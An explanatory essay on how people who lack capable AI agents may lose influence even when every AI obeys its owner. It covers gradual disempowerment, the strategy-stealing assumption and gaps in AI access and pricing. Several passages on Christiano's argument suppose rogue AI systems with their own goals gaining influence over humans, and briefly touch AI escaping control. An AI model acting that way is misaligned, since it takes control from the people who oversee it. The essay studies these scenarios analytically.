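# Disempowerment of people who do not control capable AI systems

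## Background: principals, non-principals and influence

People who do not control capable AI systems may lose influence to the people and organisations who do. This can happen slowly, through ordinary transactions, without a crime, a seizure of power, or an AI system disobeying the person who directs it. Most writing on the large-scale risks of AI deals instead with systems that pursue goals of their own, or with people who use AI to do deliberate harm. This loss of influence would remain a problem even if every system worked exactly as its owner intended, because a system's faithful service to its owner does not in itself help the people its owner deals with.

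### A tenant and a landlord

An imaginary tenant's lease is up for renewal. Her landlord has an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Overnight, the agent compares rents across the city, checks how long similar flats stood empty, drafts a new lease and estimates how large an increase the tenant would accept before moving out. The tenant has a free evening and a search engine. She signs at $1,500 a month. With the same preparation, she might have signed at $1,440. Nobody lied to her, and the difference of $720 a year is small enough that people complain about it and then forget it.

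The landlord is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation whose instructions and interests an AI system serves. The tenant is a *non-principal*, someone who is affected by an AI system but does not direct it. The agent has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what its principal wants. An agent that misreads the market and asks too little rent can still be intent-aligned, because the term describes its aims rather than its skill. The term also covers only the agent's relationship with its principal, so the tenant gains nothing from even perfect alignment with her landlord, which if anything makes the landlord's side harder for her to deal with.

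AI developers already make this distinction. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, reserves the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. In a negotiation, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. A tenant negotiating against Claude could therefore hope for honesty but not help, though Anthropic concedes that its models don't always live up to the document. Anthropic counts as non-principals only the people, agents and documents that turn up in a conversation. The definition above is wider and includes, for example, a neighbour who never talks to the landlord's agent but whose rent goes up along with the rest of the street.

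*Influence* is the ability to change outcomes one cares about, through money, work, votes, law, persuasion or refusal. The tenant can pay more, move out, take a dispute to a tribunal, organise her neighbours or vote for a council that caps rents. She keeps all of these options when the landlord uses an agent, but the agent can make several of them less effective. For example, a threat to leave carries little weight once the landlord has a good estimate of how fast he can relet the flat.

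### The gradual disempowerment thesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many small, individually reasonable steps could add up to a permanent loss of human influence. It begins with why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. It attributes this partly to explicit steering, as people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy, but mostly to an implicit influence. Institutions cannot run without people's work, consent and participation, so those in charge have had reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. The importance of this need is easy to miss because nobody has seen what happens when it goes away.

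Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% of it for over a century. Shops sell coffee to people because people have money, and most people have money because somebody wants their work. If AI systems do the work for less, most income no longer goes to workers, and consumers have less influence over what firms produce.

Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues trace mass schooling and wider political rights partly to that need. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse orders. The closest real example of the need weakening is the "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar income instead of its citizens' taxes and so has less reason to listen to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position, and if machines also did its policing, it would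 have no guards who could refuse orders.

Culture has had a looser version of the same safeguard. Ideas needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. This safeguard weakens once AI systems can produce and spread ideas without people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would let this happen because of competition. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps humans in every post falls behind its rivals. The obvious remedies can also shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, citizens come to depend on the state just when the state stops depending on them. None of this requires a plot by AI systems or anyone else, and it can continue while each system follows its instructions.

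This argument from incentives and historical analogy has fairly clear weak points. Oil wealth does not determine a country's politics. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions the argument's starting assumption that institutions serve people well enough today for people to notice drift and correct it. If institutions already serve people badly, the later steps of the argument need to be re-examined. That could make the outlook worse, or it could mean that AI deserves less of the blame.

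*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay replying to the paper, makes the most important objection here. If AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to humans as capital income. If they do, governments can tax those wages heavily and give the proceeds to people. On this reasoning, humanity as a whole keeps its economic power, though the same dynamics point strongly towards that power becoming concentrated among some humans.

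### The narrower question

Whether or not the larger thesis is right, that concession leaves open what happens to non-principals if every AI system obeys its principal.

Kulveit and colleagues mostly compare humanity as a whole with machines, which can't show how people stand relative to one another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contains a scale of effective human agency from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong human influence), with the caveat that the scale does not specify how influence is distributed among people. A world in which a few thousand people direct everything through obedient machines might score quite high on it.

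*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* argues that picturing oneself as the principal assumes a large change, because individuals would first have to gain much of the power that bureaucracies, states and corporations hold now. Without that change, the strongest systems will mostly answer to organisations, and an ordinary person will deal with them as a non-principal. A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* offers a useful analogy. Monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city, and some of them have human representatives who argue sincerely for their interests, while others have fewer or none. The representatives are perfectly loyal, but their loyalty does not help a monkey that has no representative.

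### Four ways to be a non-principal

The tenant could stand in any of four positions towards her landlord's agent, and a remedy for one may be useless in another.

A person may have *no AI agent* because she can't afford one, hasn't heard of them or doesn't want one. A subsidy would address the cost but not the reluctance.

She may have *a weaker agent*. If she drafts her reply with a free chatbot, she is the chatbot's principal but still a non-principal of the landlord's agent. Her position then depends on the gap between the two agents, which can be in availability (whether she can use an agent when she needs it), quality (how good it is) or quantity (how many she can run).

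She may rely on *an agent that serves somebody else*. Suppose the letting platform offers a "renewal helper" that answers her questions politely but is configured to fill flats at the asking price. She thinks she has help, so she stops looking for it elsewhere, which can leave her worse off than if she had no helper. Serving both parties in this way is a normal commercial arrangement. Under Anthropic's rules, both the business that builds a product on Claude and the person who uses it are principals. The business typically gets more trust, but it cannot override some user protections.

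A person may also be *unable to direct an agent* at any price. The tenant is not in this position, but her infant son is, and so are the people who will rent in the same city in fifty years. An agent could act for them only if somebody else decided its goals.

The same person can be a principal in one relationship and a non-principal in another. A landlord is a principal when he uses an AI system to deal with his tenant, and a non-principal when an insurer's system sets the premium on his building.

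### Relative and absolute loss

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous while their share of influence shrinks, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. They apply the distinction to humans versus AI systems, but it applies equally well to one person versus another.

Let the tenant live in a town of 1,000 people who each earn $40,000 a year. The town's total income is $40 million and her share of it is 0.1%. Some years later her income has doubled to $80,000, while the total has quadrupled to $160 million. Her share is now 0.05%. The general rule is

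new share = old share × (growth of her income ÷ growth of total income),

which here gives 0.1% × (2 ÷ 4). Her share falls whenever the total grows faster than her own income does, however rich she becomes. That is a relative loss. An absolute loss would be a fall in what she can actually obtain or do.

Even if a person's income doubles, her share of total income still matters for buying things in fixed supply, such as land, though it hardly matters for bread or phone calls. Suppose a town has 1,000 equal plots of land, the townspeople always spend a quarter of their total income on renting them, and other prices stay constant. At first, the town's total income is $40 million a year and hers is $40,000. A plot costs $10,000 a year, which leaves her $30,000 for everything else. After the town's income quadruples and hers doubles, a plot costs $40,000 and leaves her $40,000, so she is still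 better off. If the town's income then doubles again to $320 million while hers stays at $80,000, the plot costs $80,000 and leaves her nothing. Her shrinking share has now made her worse off in absolute terms, although her income never fell. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same process across a whole economy, with AI operations bidding up the prices of land, energy and raw materials.

Income represents influence in this example because it is easy to count. The tenant's share of the votes, by contrast, stays at one in a thousand whatever anyone earns, though how much the vote decides may change.

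### Neighbouring dangers

A coup is a deliberate seizure of power, usually illegal and sudden. The tenant's loss can happen without anyone seizing power, and every step can be lawful. Enough such losses could still lead to power concentration, where a few actors decide important matters and everyone else can no longer block, replace or escape them.

When AI escapes human control, no one can make it follow instructions. The boundary between this loss of control and gradual disempowerment is open to dispute. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe as similar to loss of control, since in both cases people can no longer affect what happens. In the narrower question, the landlord keeps full control of his agent, and the problem is that the tenant has no control over it.

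*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate or their value judgements and actions depart from their own values. The study examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential for such disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand. That harm falls on the system's own user, whereas the tenant can see her situation clearly, act on her own values and still pay the higher rent.

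### What would count as evidence

Kulveit and colleagues propose economic and political measures for the large thesis. The economic measures include labour's and AI's separate shares of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. The political measures include the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in legal processes, and the power of democratic mechanisms to change outcomes. A lasting fall in labour's share, together with votes that no longer affect policy, would support the thesis. If AI systems took over much of the work while labour's share and the effect of votes on policy held steady, that would count against it.

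Rising wages would be weak evidence against the disempowerment thesis. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. This makes the thesis hard to test in time to act on it, and critics can fairly complain that it fits both good years and bad years. Growth in total output is no better as a test, since people can suffer a relative loss while output grows.

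The narrower question needs comparisons between people, such as whether a tenant pays more when the landlord uses an AI agent than a similar tenant whose landlord does not, and whether the difference shrinks when the tenant gets an agent too. Simply comparing people with and without AI would prove little, because richer people can buy better AI and may have struck better bargains before it existed. Studies that assign agents at random avoid this problem. Evidence against the worry would include cheap agents closing the gap within a few years, or people without AI winning disputes and elections as often as before.

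Some of the disagreement cannot be settled by more data. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an assessment of lost agency rests partly on normative judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. If the landlord's agent raises the rent but also gets the boiler fixed within the hour, some tenants would happily accept the trade, while others would want to know what they could do if the agent's next decision went against them.

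## The strategy-stealing assumption and people without capable AI

An obvious reply to the tenant's problem is that she can do whatever her landlord does. If an agent helps him compare rents, another can help her do the same, and the two end up roughly where they started. Researchers who think about the long-run effects of AI call the general form of this reply the *strategy-stealing assumption*: for any strategy that one group can use to gain influence, a group of similar size has an equally effective one. If this were true of people without capable AI, there would be much less reason to worry about them.

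The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a cross anywhere and then follow that strategy as if she were the second player, playing anywhere if it called for a square she already had. Her extra cross can't hurt her, so both players would be certain to win. That is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The argument doesn't require anyone to spy on an opponent or know what the strategy is. It requires only that both players have the same moves with the same results, and that an extra move never does harm. Chess fails the last condition because players must sometimes make a losing move when they would be better off passing.

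### Ninety-nine groups against one

Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* proves a related result about many players who act at once. In a unit-sum game, each player picks an action, and the rules divide a prize into non-negative shares that add up to 1. The division depends on the actions and on some fact about the world that the players may not know. The game is symmetric if players who swap actions also swap shares, so that nobody has a built-in advantage.

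Suppose a rival coalition contains 1% of the players, and the other 99% split into 99 groups of the same size. Each group copies the rival's policy, making any random choices independently. Because the game is symmetric and all 100 groups follow the same policy, each can expect 1/100 of the prize. The 99 groups together can therefore expect 99/100, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. In general, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k.

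This guarantee increases in steps. A coalition with 60% of the players is guaranteed only half the prize, because the next step begins at two-thirds. According to a commenter on Taylor's post, this guarantee can't be improved, since in some games even a coalition of nearly two-thirds can't get more than half.

A coalition with fewer than half the players has no useful guarantee, and another of Taylor's theorems shows how badly it can do. In one example game, everyone names a number from 1 to 1,000, and the players who named the most popular number split the prize. A coalition with more than half the players secretly draws a number at random, and all its members name it. Each outsider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of naming the same number, so the outsiders together can expect at most a thousandth of the prize, even if they make up 49% of the players.

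When people apply these results to the real world, a "player" is a unit of whatever decides the outcome, such as a dollar or a vote. People without capable AI could be a large majority of the population and still hold a minority of the money. If money decided the outcome, Taylor's result would guarantee them nothing.

### From games to flexible influence

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied Taylor's argument to a world in which AI systems with their own goals control 1% of resources and humans control the rest. Humans would end up with 99% of the influence only if, for every strategy the AI systems could use, a similarly sized group of humans could gain about as much *flexible influence*. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

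The assumption holds most easily for making money, because an AI system that serves humans can do exactly what the rogue system does and send the proceeds to a different bank account. A parliament with obscure rules that happen to favour one side's values is a harder case, because the other side might have to set up a new parliament. Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on. In a poll attached to the essay, 18 of the 23 readers who put a probability on that claim gave less than 50%, and the median was 28%. The poll was small and self-selected, so it is better evidence of how unsettled the idea is than of whether it's right.

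Christiano had rogue AI in mind. To apply the argument to obedient AI, let the 1% belong to a company whose agents do what it wants, and the 99% to people without such agents. These people keep their share if four premises hold:

1. *Equal access to strategies.* Whatever the company can do, an equally wealthy group of the others can do too.
2. *Returns proportional to resources.* A dollar in a small account gains as much as a dollar in a large one.
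3. *Ability to coordinate.* Where a strategy takes a large group, people can form one that acts together as well as the company does.
4. *Equal willingness to invest.* People put as large a part of their resources into gaining influence as the company does.

### Copying a strategy without the tool

Christiano ranks a lack of alignment as the most important of the eleven ways he thinks his assumption could fail. Suppose people can build very capable AI systems, but every such system would try to fill the universe with paperclips. Building one is then a good strategy for anyone who wants paperclips, but people with other goals can't copy that strategy to get what they want.

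Lack of access to capable AI breaks the argument at the same step as misalignment does. The landlord's strategy is to have a capable agent prepare the negotiation. The tenant can't copy that strategy if her agent works for something other than her, or if she has no agent at all. The 99 groups then can't all do what their rival does, so they lose the symmetry that gave them 99%. Solving alignment repairs this step only for people who have an aligned system.

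*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay on Christiano's argument, distinguishes not knowing a competitor's strategy from lacking the skill to carry it out. A hedge fund may have no idea how a competitor makes its money, because the competitor keeps it secret. Or the fund may know that the competitor trains a model on past prices, but have no engineers who could do the same. More detail can make up for less skill, since the fund could manage without good engineers if it had the competitor's source code and data. The essay generalises this into the claim that any sufficiently detailed understanding makes a strategy easy to carry out, which seems too strong. One of its own examples is AlphaGo, which plays Go by searching through huge numbers of possible moves. A person who understands that search completely still can't do it in her head. Publishing the design of the landlord's agent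 would help a tenant who had plenty of computing power but no expertise, but would do almost nothing for a tenant who had neither.

Commenting on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai raised the possibility of strategies too subtle for the other side to observe or understand. Christiano answered that the aligned system would find the strategy by using the same procedure its rival had used, rather than by watching the rival and copying it. This is a good answer for someone with an equally capable system. It also helps with a difficulty Taylor had noticed, that the best action usually depends on one's position. If one investor buys a corner building, for example, another can still search for buildings like it. A person without capable AI can't use this answer because she lacks the procedure for finding strategies.

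People with savings can partly get around the problem by buying shares in companies that use AI well, which would give them some of the capital income that AI generates. This does little for someone whose influence came from her work, and dividends are no substitute for a capable AI when she has to negotiate a lease.

### Entry costs and pooling

Returns may not be proportional even when everyone knows the strategy and could carry it out. Suppose a town has one investor with $10 million and 900 households with $100,000 each, who together hold 90% of the money. Over some period, ordinary savings grow by half. A custom-built AI system would triple any money put into it, but costs $2 million to set up. The investor pays for the setup, puts in the remaining $8 million, and ends with $24 million. The households know exactly what the investor did, but none of them can pay for the setup, so together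 they go from $90 million to $135 million. Their share of the town's money falls from 90% to about 85%.

If the households form nine pools of $10 million, each pool can do what the investor did, and their share stays at 90%. A single pool of $90 million does even better, because it pays the entry cost only once. It ends with $264 million, almost 92% of the total. The entry cost doesn't defeat Taylor's argument, then, since that argument compares groups of equal size. It defeats people who can't pool their money, and whether they can is a question about coordination. (The example covers a single round. Whether returns keep rising as a fortune grows is a further question.)

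Taylor pointed out that the majority can copy a strategy without acting as one body, because each of its groups needs only as much internal coordination as a rival of the same size has. Even that much is hard for a hundred households facing a company. The company starts with a manager, a bank account and contracts, while the households first have to find each other.

Christiano lists short-term coordination among the ways the assumption could fail. AI systems may have goals that they can write down precisely, which would let them merge their efforts behind an explicit compromise. Humans with vaguer and more varied goals would need some way of governing what they own together. He thought humans have tolerable solutions, such as dividing the proceeds fairly, letting members veto certain uses, or relying on trusted parties. They could also hold a lottery in which everyone puts in a stake and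 one winner controls the whole pool, which creates a large holding without anyone having to agree on what it's for.

The lottery makes sense for someone who cares only about expected influence over the far future, but not for a family that has to pay the rent next month. A household that stakes its $100,000 against 99 others has a 1% chance of controlling $10 million, which the AI system would turn into $24 million. Its expected wealth is $240,000, compared with $150,000 if it saves alone, but it has a 99% chance of ending up with nothing. Pension funds and credit unions pool money without this risk, though their members have to trust whoever runs them.

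More generally, Christiano expects groups with different preferences to reach efficient outcomes eventually, because everyone would prefer some change to an inefficient one. Wei Dai replied that this amounts to saying coordination is easy in the long run, which might not be true. People without AI already have a problem in the short run, because they need the pool before the other side has pulled ahead.

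### Unequal investment

People want many things besides influence over the future, and what they spend on those other things doesn't compete for it. Let a rival hold a share s of all resources and invest a fraction a of it, while everyone else invests a fraction b of theirs. If returns are equal, the rival's share of influence becomes

(s × a) ÷ (s × a + (1 − s) × b).

In Christiano's example, an AI system holds 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on gaining influence, while humans hold 99% and spend a tenth of it that way. The AI system's share of influence is then 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.099), or about 9.2%, which he rounds to 10%. That is about nine times its share of resources, and it got there using only strategies that humans could have copied.

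People without capable AI often can't afford to invest much, even if they are willing, because rent and food take most of their income. Their rivals may also start with far more than 1% of resources. If the people and companies that direct capable AI hold 30% of resources and invest half of them, while everyone else holds 70% and invests 5% of them, the first group ends up with 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.035), or 81% of the influence.

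Christiano describes the loss in his example as a one-time advantage for the AI system, and adds that a majority might recover it, for instance by taxing savers. The loss happens only once if people save their remaining tenth and it grows as fast as the AI system's money. If they spend nine-tenths of what they have left in each period, the ratio of their money to the AI system's falls from 99:1 to 9.9:1 and then to 0.99:1, so after two periods the side that began with 1% has slightly more than half.

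A comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues extends the one-time argument to people who won't listen to AI advice. If only 1% of people listen properly, humanity's control over the future might shrink a hundredfold, but not to zero, because the listeners would keep their share. The other 99% would lose their influence, so the argument is much less reassuring for them than it may be for humanity as a whole.

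### Moves with different results

In noughts and crosses, both players have the same moves with the same results. Several of Christiano's other failures involve moves that are formally open to everyone but work for only one side. Lukas Finnveden, in a comment on the essay, argued that some of these failures arise because the prize in Taylor's unit-sum games has a fixed size, while a real rival can threaten to destroy part of it.

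Christiano's example of such *value-sensitive bargaining* is a world where 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another. The 1% threaten to destroy everything unless they get half, and the majority can't usefully make the same threat. He had no strong view on how serious this problem is. An everyday form of it is the threat to walk away from a deal. A landlord with 500 flats who leaves one empty for two months loses 2 of his 6,000 flat-months that year. The tenant can also refuse to sign, but she can't go two months without a home. An agent of her own might tell her how long he is likely to hold out, but she would still need somewhere to live in the meantime.

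Persuasion can also favor one side. It may be easier to win people over to a simple ideology than to a subtle set of values, so supporters of the simple ideology may gain more from campaigning than anyone else. Christiano thinks this could matter even before AI systems become powerful. Capable AI adds a second imbalance because the side that has it can search through a huge number of arguments for one that works. People without AI would be the targets of those arguments and would have no comparable help in checking them.

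Christiano worries less about the assumption failing because of recklessness. An actor who doesn't mind destroying the world can use productive but dangerous strategies that careful people must avoid. He doubts that this matters much, because anyone who wants to cause extinction can probably do so more easily on purpose than others can by accident. At a smaller scale, the problem looks worse for people without AI. A lender that rushes out an untested system for deciding loans gets the savings, while wrongly rejected applicants bear much of the harm from its mistakes. A careful lender can't match those savings without taking the same risk, and the applicants have no comparable risk they could take for their own benefit.

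### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai argued in his comments on Christiano's essay that people could still lose even if everyone had an aligned agent. Christiano wants AI systems to be *corrigible*, which means roughly that they keep their users informed and in control, and accept correction. But users make mistakes, and a system that defers to those mistakes will do worse than one that plans far ahead and pursues a goal directly. Wei Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. He might see that his opponent is getting into better positions, but his only remedy would be to let a program of his own that plays only to win choose every move.

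Christiano replied that Wei Dai was reading "short-term preferences" too narrowly. The instruction he had in mind was closer to "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" than to starting a car company because car companies are profitable. A user doesn't need to know which resources will be valuable, as long as she wants her agent to gather the useful ones and let her decide how to use them. Even an agent that understood nothing about her could look for strategies that serve many different long-term goals, and should do no worse than a rival that did the same.

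Wei Dai wasn't satisfied, because Christiano had earlier described systems that learn much narrower aims, such as the user's aim of scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. Wei Dai suspected him of using the narrow meaning of "preferences" to argue that the systems are safe and the broad one to argue that they can compete. Christiano explained that the narrow systems were steps in training, not the AI that people would finally use, and that by a user's preferences he meant what she would want on reflection. This cleared up part of the confusion but raised another question, because a person's considered wishes may differ from what she is asking for now. The exchange ended without agreement.

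Christiano and Wei Dai both assumed that the user has an agent, so neither of their answers gives a strategy to someone without one. If Christiano is right, a good agent lets its user keep pace without following everything it does. Wei Dai's view implies that a tenant who insists on understanding and approving each step will fall behind a landlord who doesn't, even if their agents are identical.

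### Stopping the other side instead of copying it

Near the end of his essay, Christiano observes that a large coalition doesn't have to copy a minority, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad. This is the most useful point in the essay for people without capable AI, since they don't need to own an AI system to ban or tax one. The 900 households in the example have 900 of the town's 901 votes. If they taxed the investor $8.1 million and shared the money, they would again hold 90% of the town's wealth. The investor would keep $15.9 million, slightly more than the $15 million that ordinary savings would have brought.

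This works only while votes decide the matter. The households have to notice what is happening and agree on a response, officials have to be willing to collect the tax, and the investor has to be unable to move to the next town. Persuasion and threats can undo each of these conditions, so the problems that keep people from copying a strategy can also keep them from stopping it. In a comment summarising Christiano's essay, Rohin Shah agreed that a side with 99% of resources and no infighting would probably keep 99%, but he was unsure how the world would arrive at such a favourable division. People without AI can be reasonably sure of a majority only where each person has an equal vote.

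The strategy-stealing assumption therefore fails for individuals. A person without capable AI generally can't match an equally wealthy person who has it, however well she understands what the other is doing. As a group, people without capable AI can roughly keep their share of influence if they have a majority of whatever decides the outcome and can act together, either to obtain comparable AI or to restrain those who use it. If they do this by competing, they must also invest about the same fraction of their resources as the other side does.

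Wei Dai suggested treating strategy-stealing more as a goal than as an assumption, and Christiano agreed that the goal deserved its own name. The most direct way to pursue it for people without AI would be to give each of them a capable agent. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* wondered whether much of the disagreement over disempowerment is about whether everyone will get one. People also dispute whether that would be enough. Even the conditional version of the assumption leaves some people out. The residents of one unprofitable village, for example, may lack capable AI, hold little money and make up a tiny part of the electorate, so they would be too few to copy the other side or to stop it.

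## How access to AI differs: prices, computing power and restricted release

A tenant needs an AI agent roughly as good as her landlord's to do what he does with his. Almost anyone with an internet connection can use some AI system for free, but heavy users pay hundreds of dollars a month, and AI companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves. How much this disadvantages her depends on what the extra money buys and how quickly cheaper systems catch up.

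### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) introduced the distinction between gaps in availability, quality and quantity. For an agent to be available to a tenant, somebody has to offer one that she can legally use where she lives, and she has to be able to use it despite its price, her language or her inexperience with computers. Access to a model alone does not give her an agent. A chatbot can advise her on rents, but it needs further software to search letting sites and send a counter-offer, and only a few providers make good software of that kind.

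Quality covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, use of outside tools and disposition (an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service). The gap between two people's agents can close in one of these and stay wide in another. If a rental platform sold its records of agreed rents only to landlords, a tenant's AI agent would have to guess from advertised rents, however intelligent it was. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality, because they determine how hard a task an agent can do and whether it can act or only advise.

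Delegating work to AI agents differs from owning a better tool mainly in how much work can get done. A better spreadsheet might let a landlord review eight leases a day instead of four, but he still has to do the reviewing himself. Agents can review all 500 of his leases overnight, so he is limited by what he will pay rather than by how many hours he has. Sharp and colleagues compare this to directing a workforce. They also point out that agents, unlike spreadsheets, can compete directly with one another.

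Rich people and companies could always hire people to do work for them, so the advantage of being able to delegate isn't entirely new. Agents make delegation much cheaper, which also helps a tenant who could never have afforded an assistant, but the tenant's landlord gains more, mainly because he has more work to delegate.

Extra agents don't always help, because near-identical agents tend to repeat one another's work. But a group with different models, instructions or tools can sometimes beat a single stronger agent. A person with little money can therefore make up for some of the weakness of cheaper agents by running several varied ones, though a company can buy agents that are both better and more numerous.

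### What a subscription buys

Quick Online Tips' *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini Plans Compared* (2026) lists US prices for individual plans as of 1 November 2026, and OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* gives the company's higher prices. Together they look like this:

| Monthly price | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Claude (Anthropic) | Gemini (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Free | Free | Free |
| Under $10 | Go, $8 | none | AI Plus, $4.99 |
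| About $20 | Plus | Pro | AI Pro |
| About $100 | Pro 100 | Max, 5 times Pro's usage | AI Ultra, 5 times AI Pro's limits |
| About $200 | Pro 200 | Ultra, 10 times Pro's weekly usage | AI Ultra, 20 times AI Pro's limits |
| $500 | Pro 500 | none | none |

Paying $20 changes which models a person can use. Anthropic gives free users its Sonnet and Haiku models and adds the more capable Opus at $20. Only plans costing $100 or more include Fable, its top line, and subscribers can spend at most half of their weekly allowance on it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 on your plan*, a $20 subscriber who wants Fable has to buy usage credits or move to a more expensive plan. OpenAI's $8 plan, ChatGPT Go, may carry advertising. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go* states that the plan's reasoning mode uses GPT-5.6 Luna and that the plan excludes GPT-5.6 Sol. The $20 plan includes Sol and the stronger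 GPT-6 Astra, according to the software company Lindy. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus* adds that the $20 plan gives subscribers priority access at busy times.

Above $100, customers mostly pay for more use of the same models. The $500 plan also includes "Ultrafast" versions of OpenAI's Astra and Sol models. An ordinary user may never notice the difference. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*, someone who only chats with ChatGPT is very unlikely to reach the limits, but someone who writes a lot of code with it might.

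Subscribers can't be sure that their plan will include as much usage next month as it does this month. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped including Fable 5 in the $20 plan's limits, gave those subscribers a one-time $100 credit and then charged them by usage, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. OpenAI halved the usage on its $200 plan from 30 October, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*. It kept the price the same and attributed the lower allowance to more efficient models. In November, OpenAI corrected a billing mistake that had made its new GPT-6.2 models look cheaper to use, and subscribers then reached their limits up to 40% faster. If every task uses 1.4 times as much of the allowance, a plan covers about 71% (1 ÷ 1.4) of the work it covered before.

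### Paying by the token

Businesses and software developers often pay by the *token*, a unit of text such as a word or part of one. In autumn 2026, before GPT-6.2 came out, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Sol cost a fifth as much. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 in June at the same prices as Astra, according to Yellow's *Claude Fable 5 Costs Double Opus But Stays Free Until June 22*.

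Suppose the landlord's agent reads 200,000 tokens of listings and old leases and writes 20,000 tokens of analysis. This costs $3 with Astra ($2 for reading and $1 for writing) and 60 cents with Sol. Both amounts are trivial compared with the $720 a year at stake in the tenant's lease, so she could afford the same preparation if she knew how to set it up. The landlord can repeat it for all 500 flats for $1,500 with Astra. At these prices, the cost of tokens does not keep people from getting help with one ordinary task, but it matters for work that someone repeats thousands of times and for problems so hard that a single answer takes hundreds or thousands of dollars of computing.

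### How inference compute buys results

*Inference compute* is the computing power spent when a trained model works on a task. A user who pays for more of it can have the model reason for longer or try again. OpenAI sells longer reasoning in steps. Its menu for business customers lists Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro, and selecting Pro switches to Astra.

Trying again is easier to analyse. Let a model have a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and let a reliable checker recognise a correct answer. All n attempts fail with probability 0.8ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

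1 − 0.8ⁿ.

This gives 20% for one attempt, 67% for five, 89% for ten and 99% for twenty. Somebody who can pay for ten attempts therefore has a large advantage over somebody who can pay for only one, but paying for a hundred adds little more.

The calculation depends on the checker. Without one, ten attempts produce ten answers, of which perhaps two are right, and the user may not know which. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model always solves one problem in five and never solves the other four, its success rate is still 20%, but ten attempts are no better than one. Repeated attempts help most when the model sometimes solves the problem and its answers are easy to check, as with computer code that has good tests. They help less with a tenant's negotiating letter, because the tenant can't check in advance which of ten versions will work.

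Mathematics is an unusually clean test because computers can check proofs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, introduced 68 conjectures in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised each of them, and nobody had settled any by August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

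Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, many of them with larger budgets, which raised the number of solved problems from two to five. The whole effort cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the fixed-budget run, so the average cost per solution rose from about $10,000 to at least $44,000. The comparison is rough because the extra attempts followed no fixed plan and some were on problems Astra had already solved.

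Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, solved three others in only some attempts, and failed all 172 attempts at 56 more. Paying for repeated attempts therefore made a difference only for the three problems that Astra solved some of the time.

A modest budget increase could still matter a great deal for a problem in that group. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the test software calculated costs at an older model's lower rates, which allowed some attempts to exceed the $300 limit. In one of these, which cost $405, Astra disproved a conjecture from 1931 that was probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom left this result out of the official score because the attempt went over the limit.

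Better tools may improve results more than additional attempts do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* describes a test of 2025 models in which 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other set of runs had solved, while 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems. Epoch AI attributed the difference to ChatGPT Agent being the only model that could search the web.

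### Models that outsiders cannot buy

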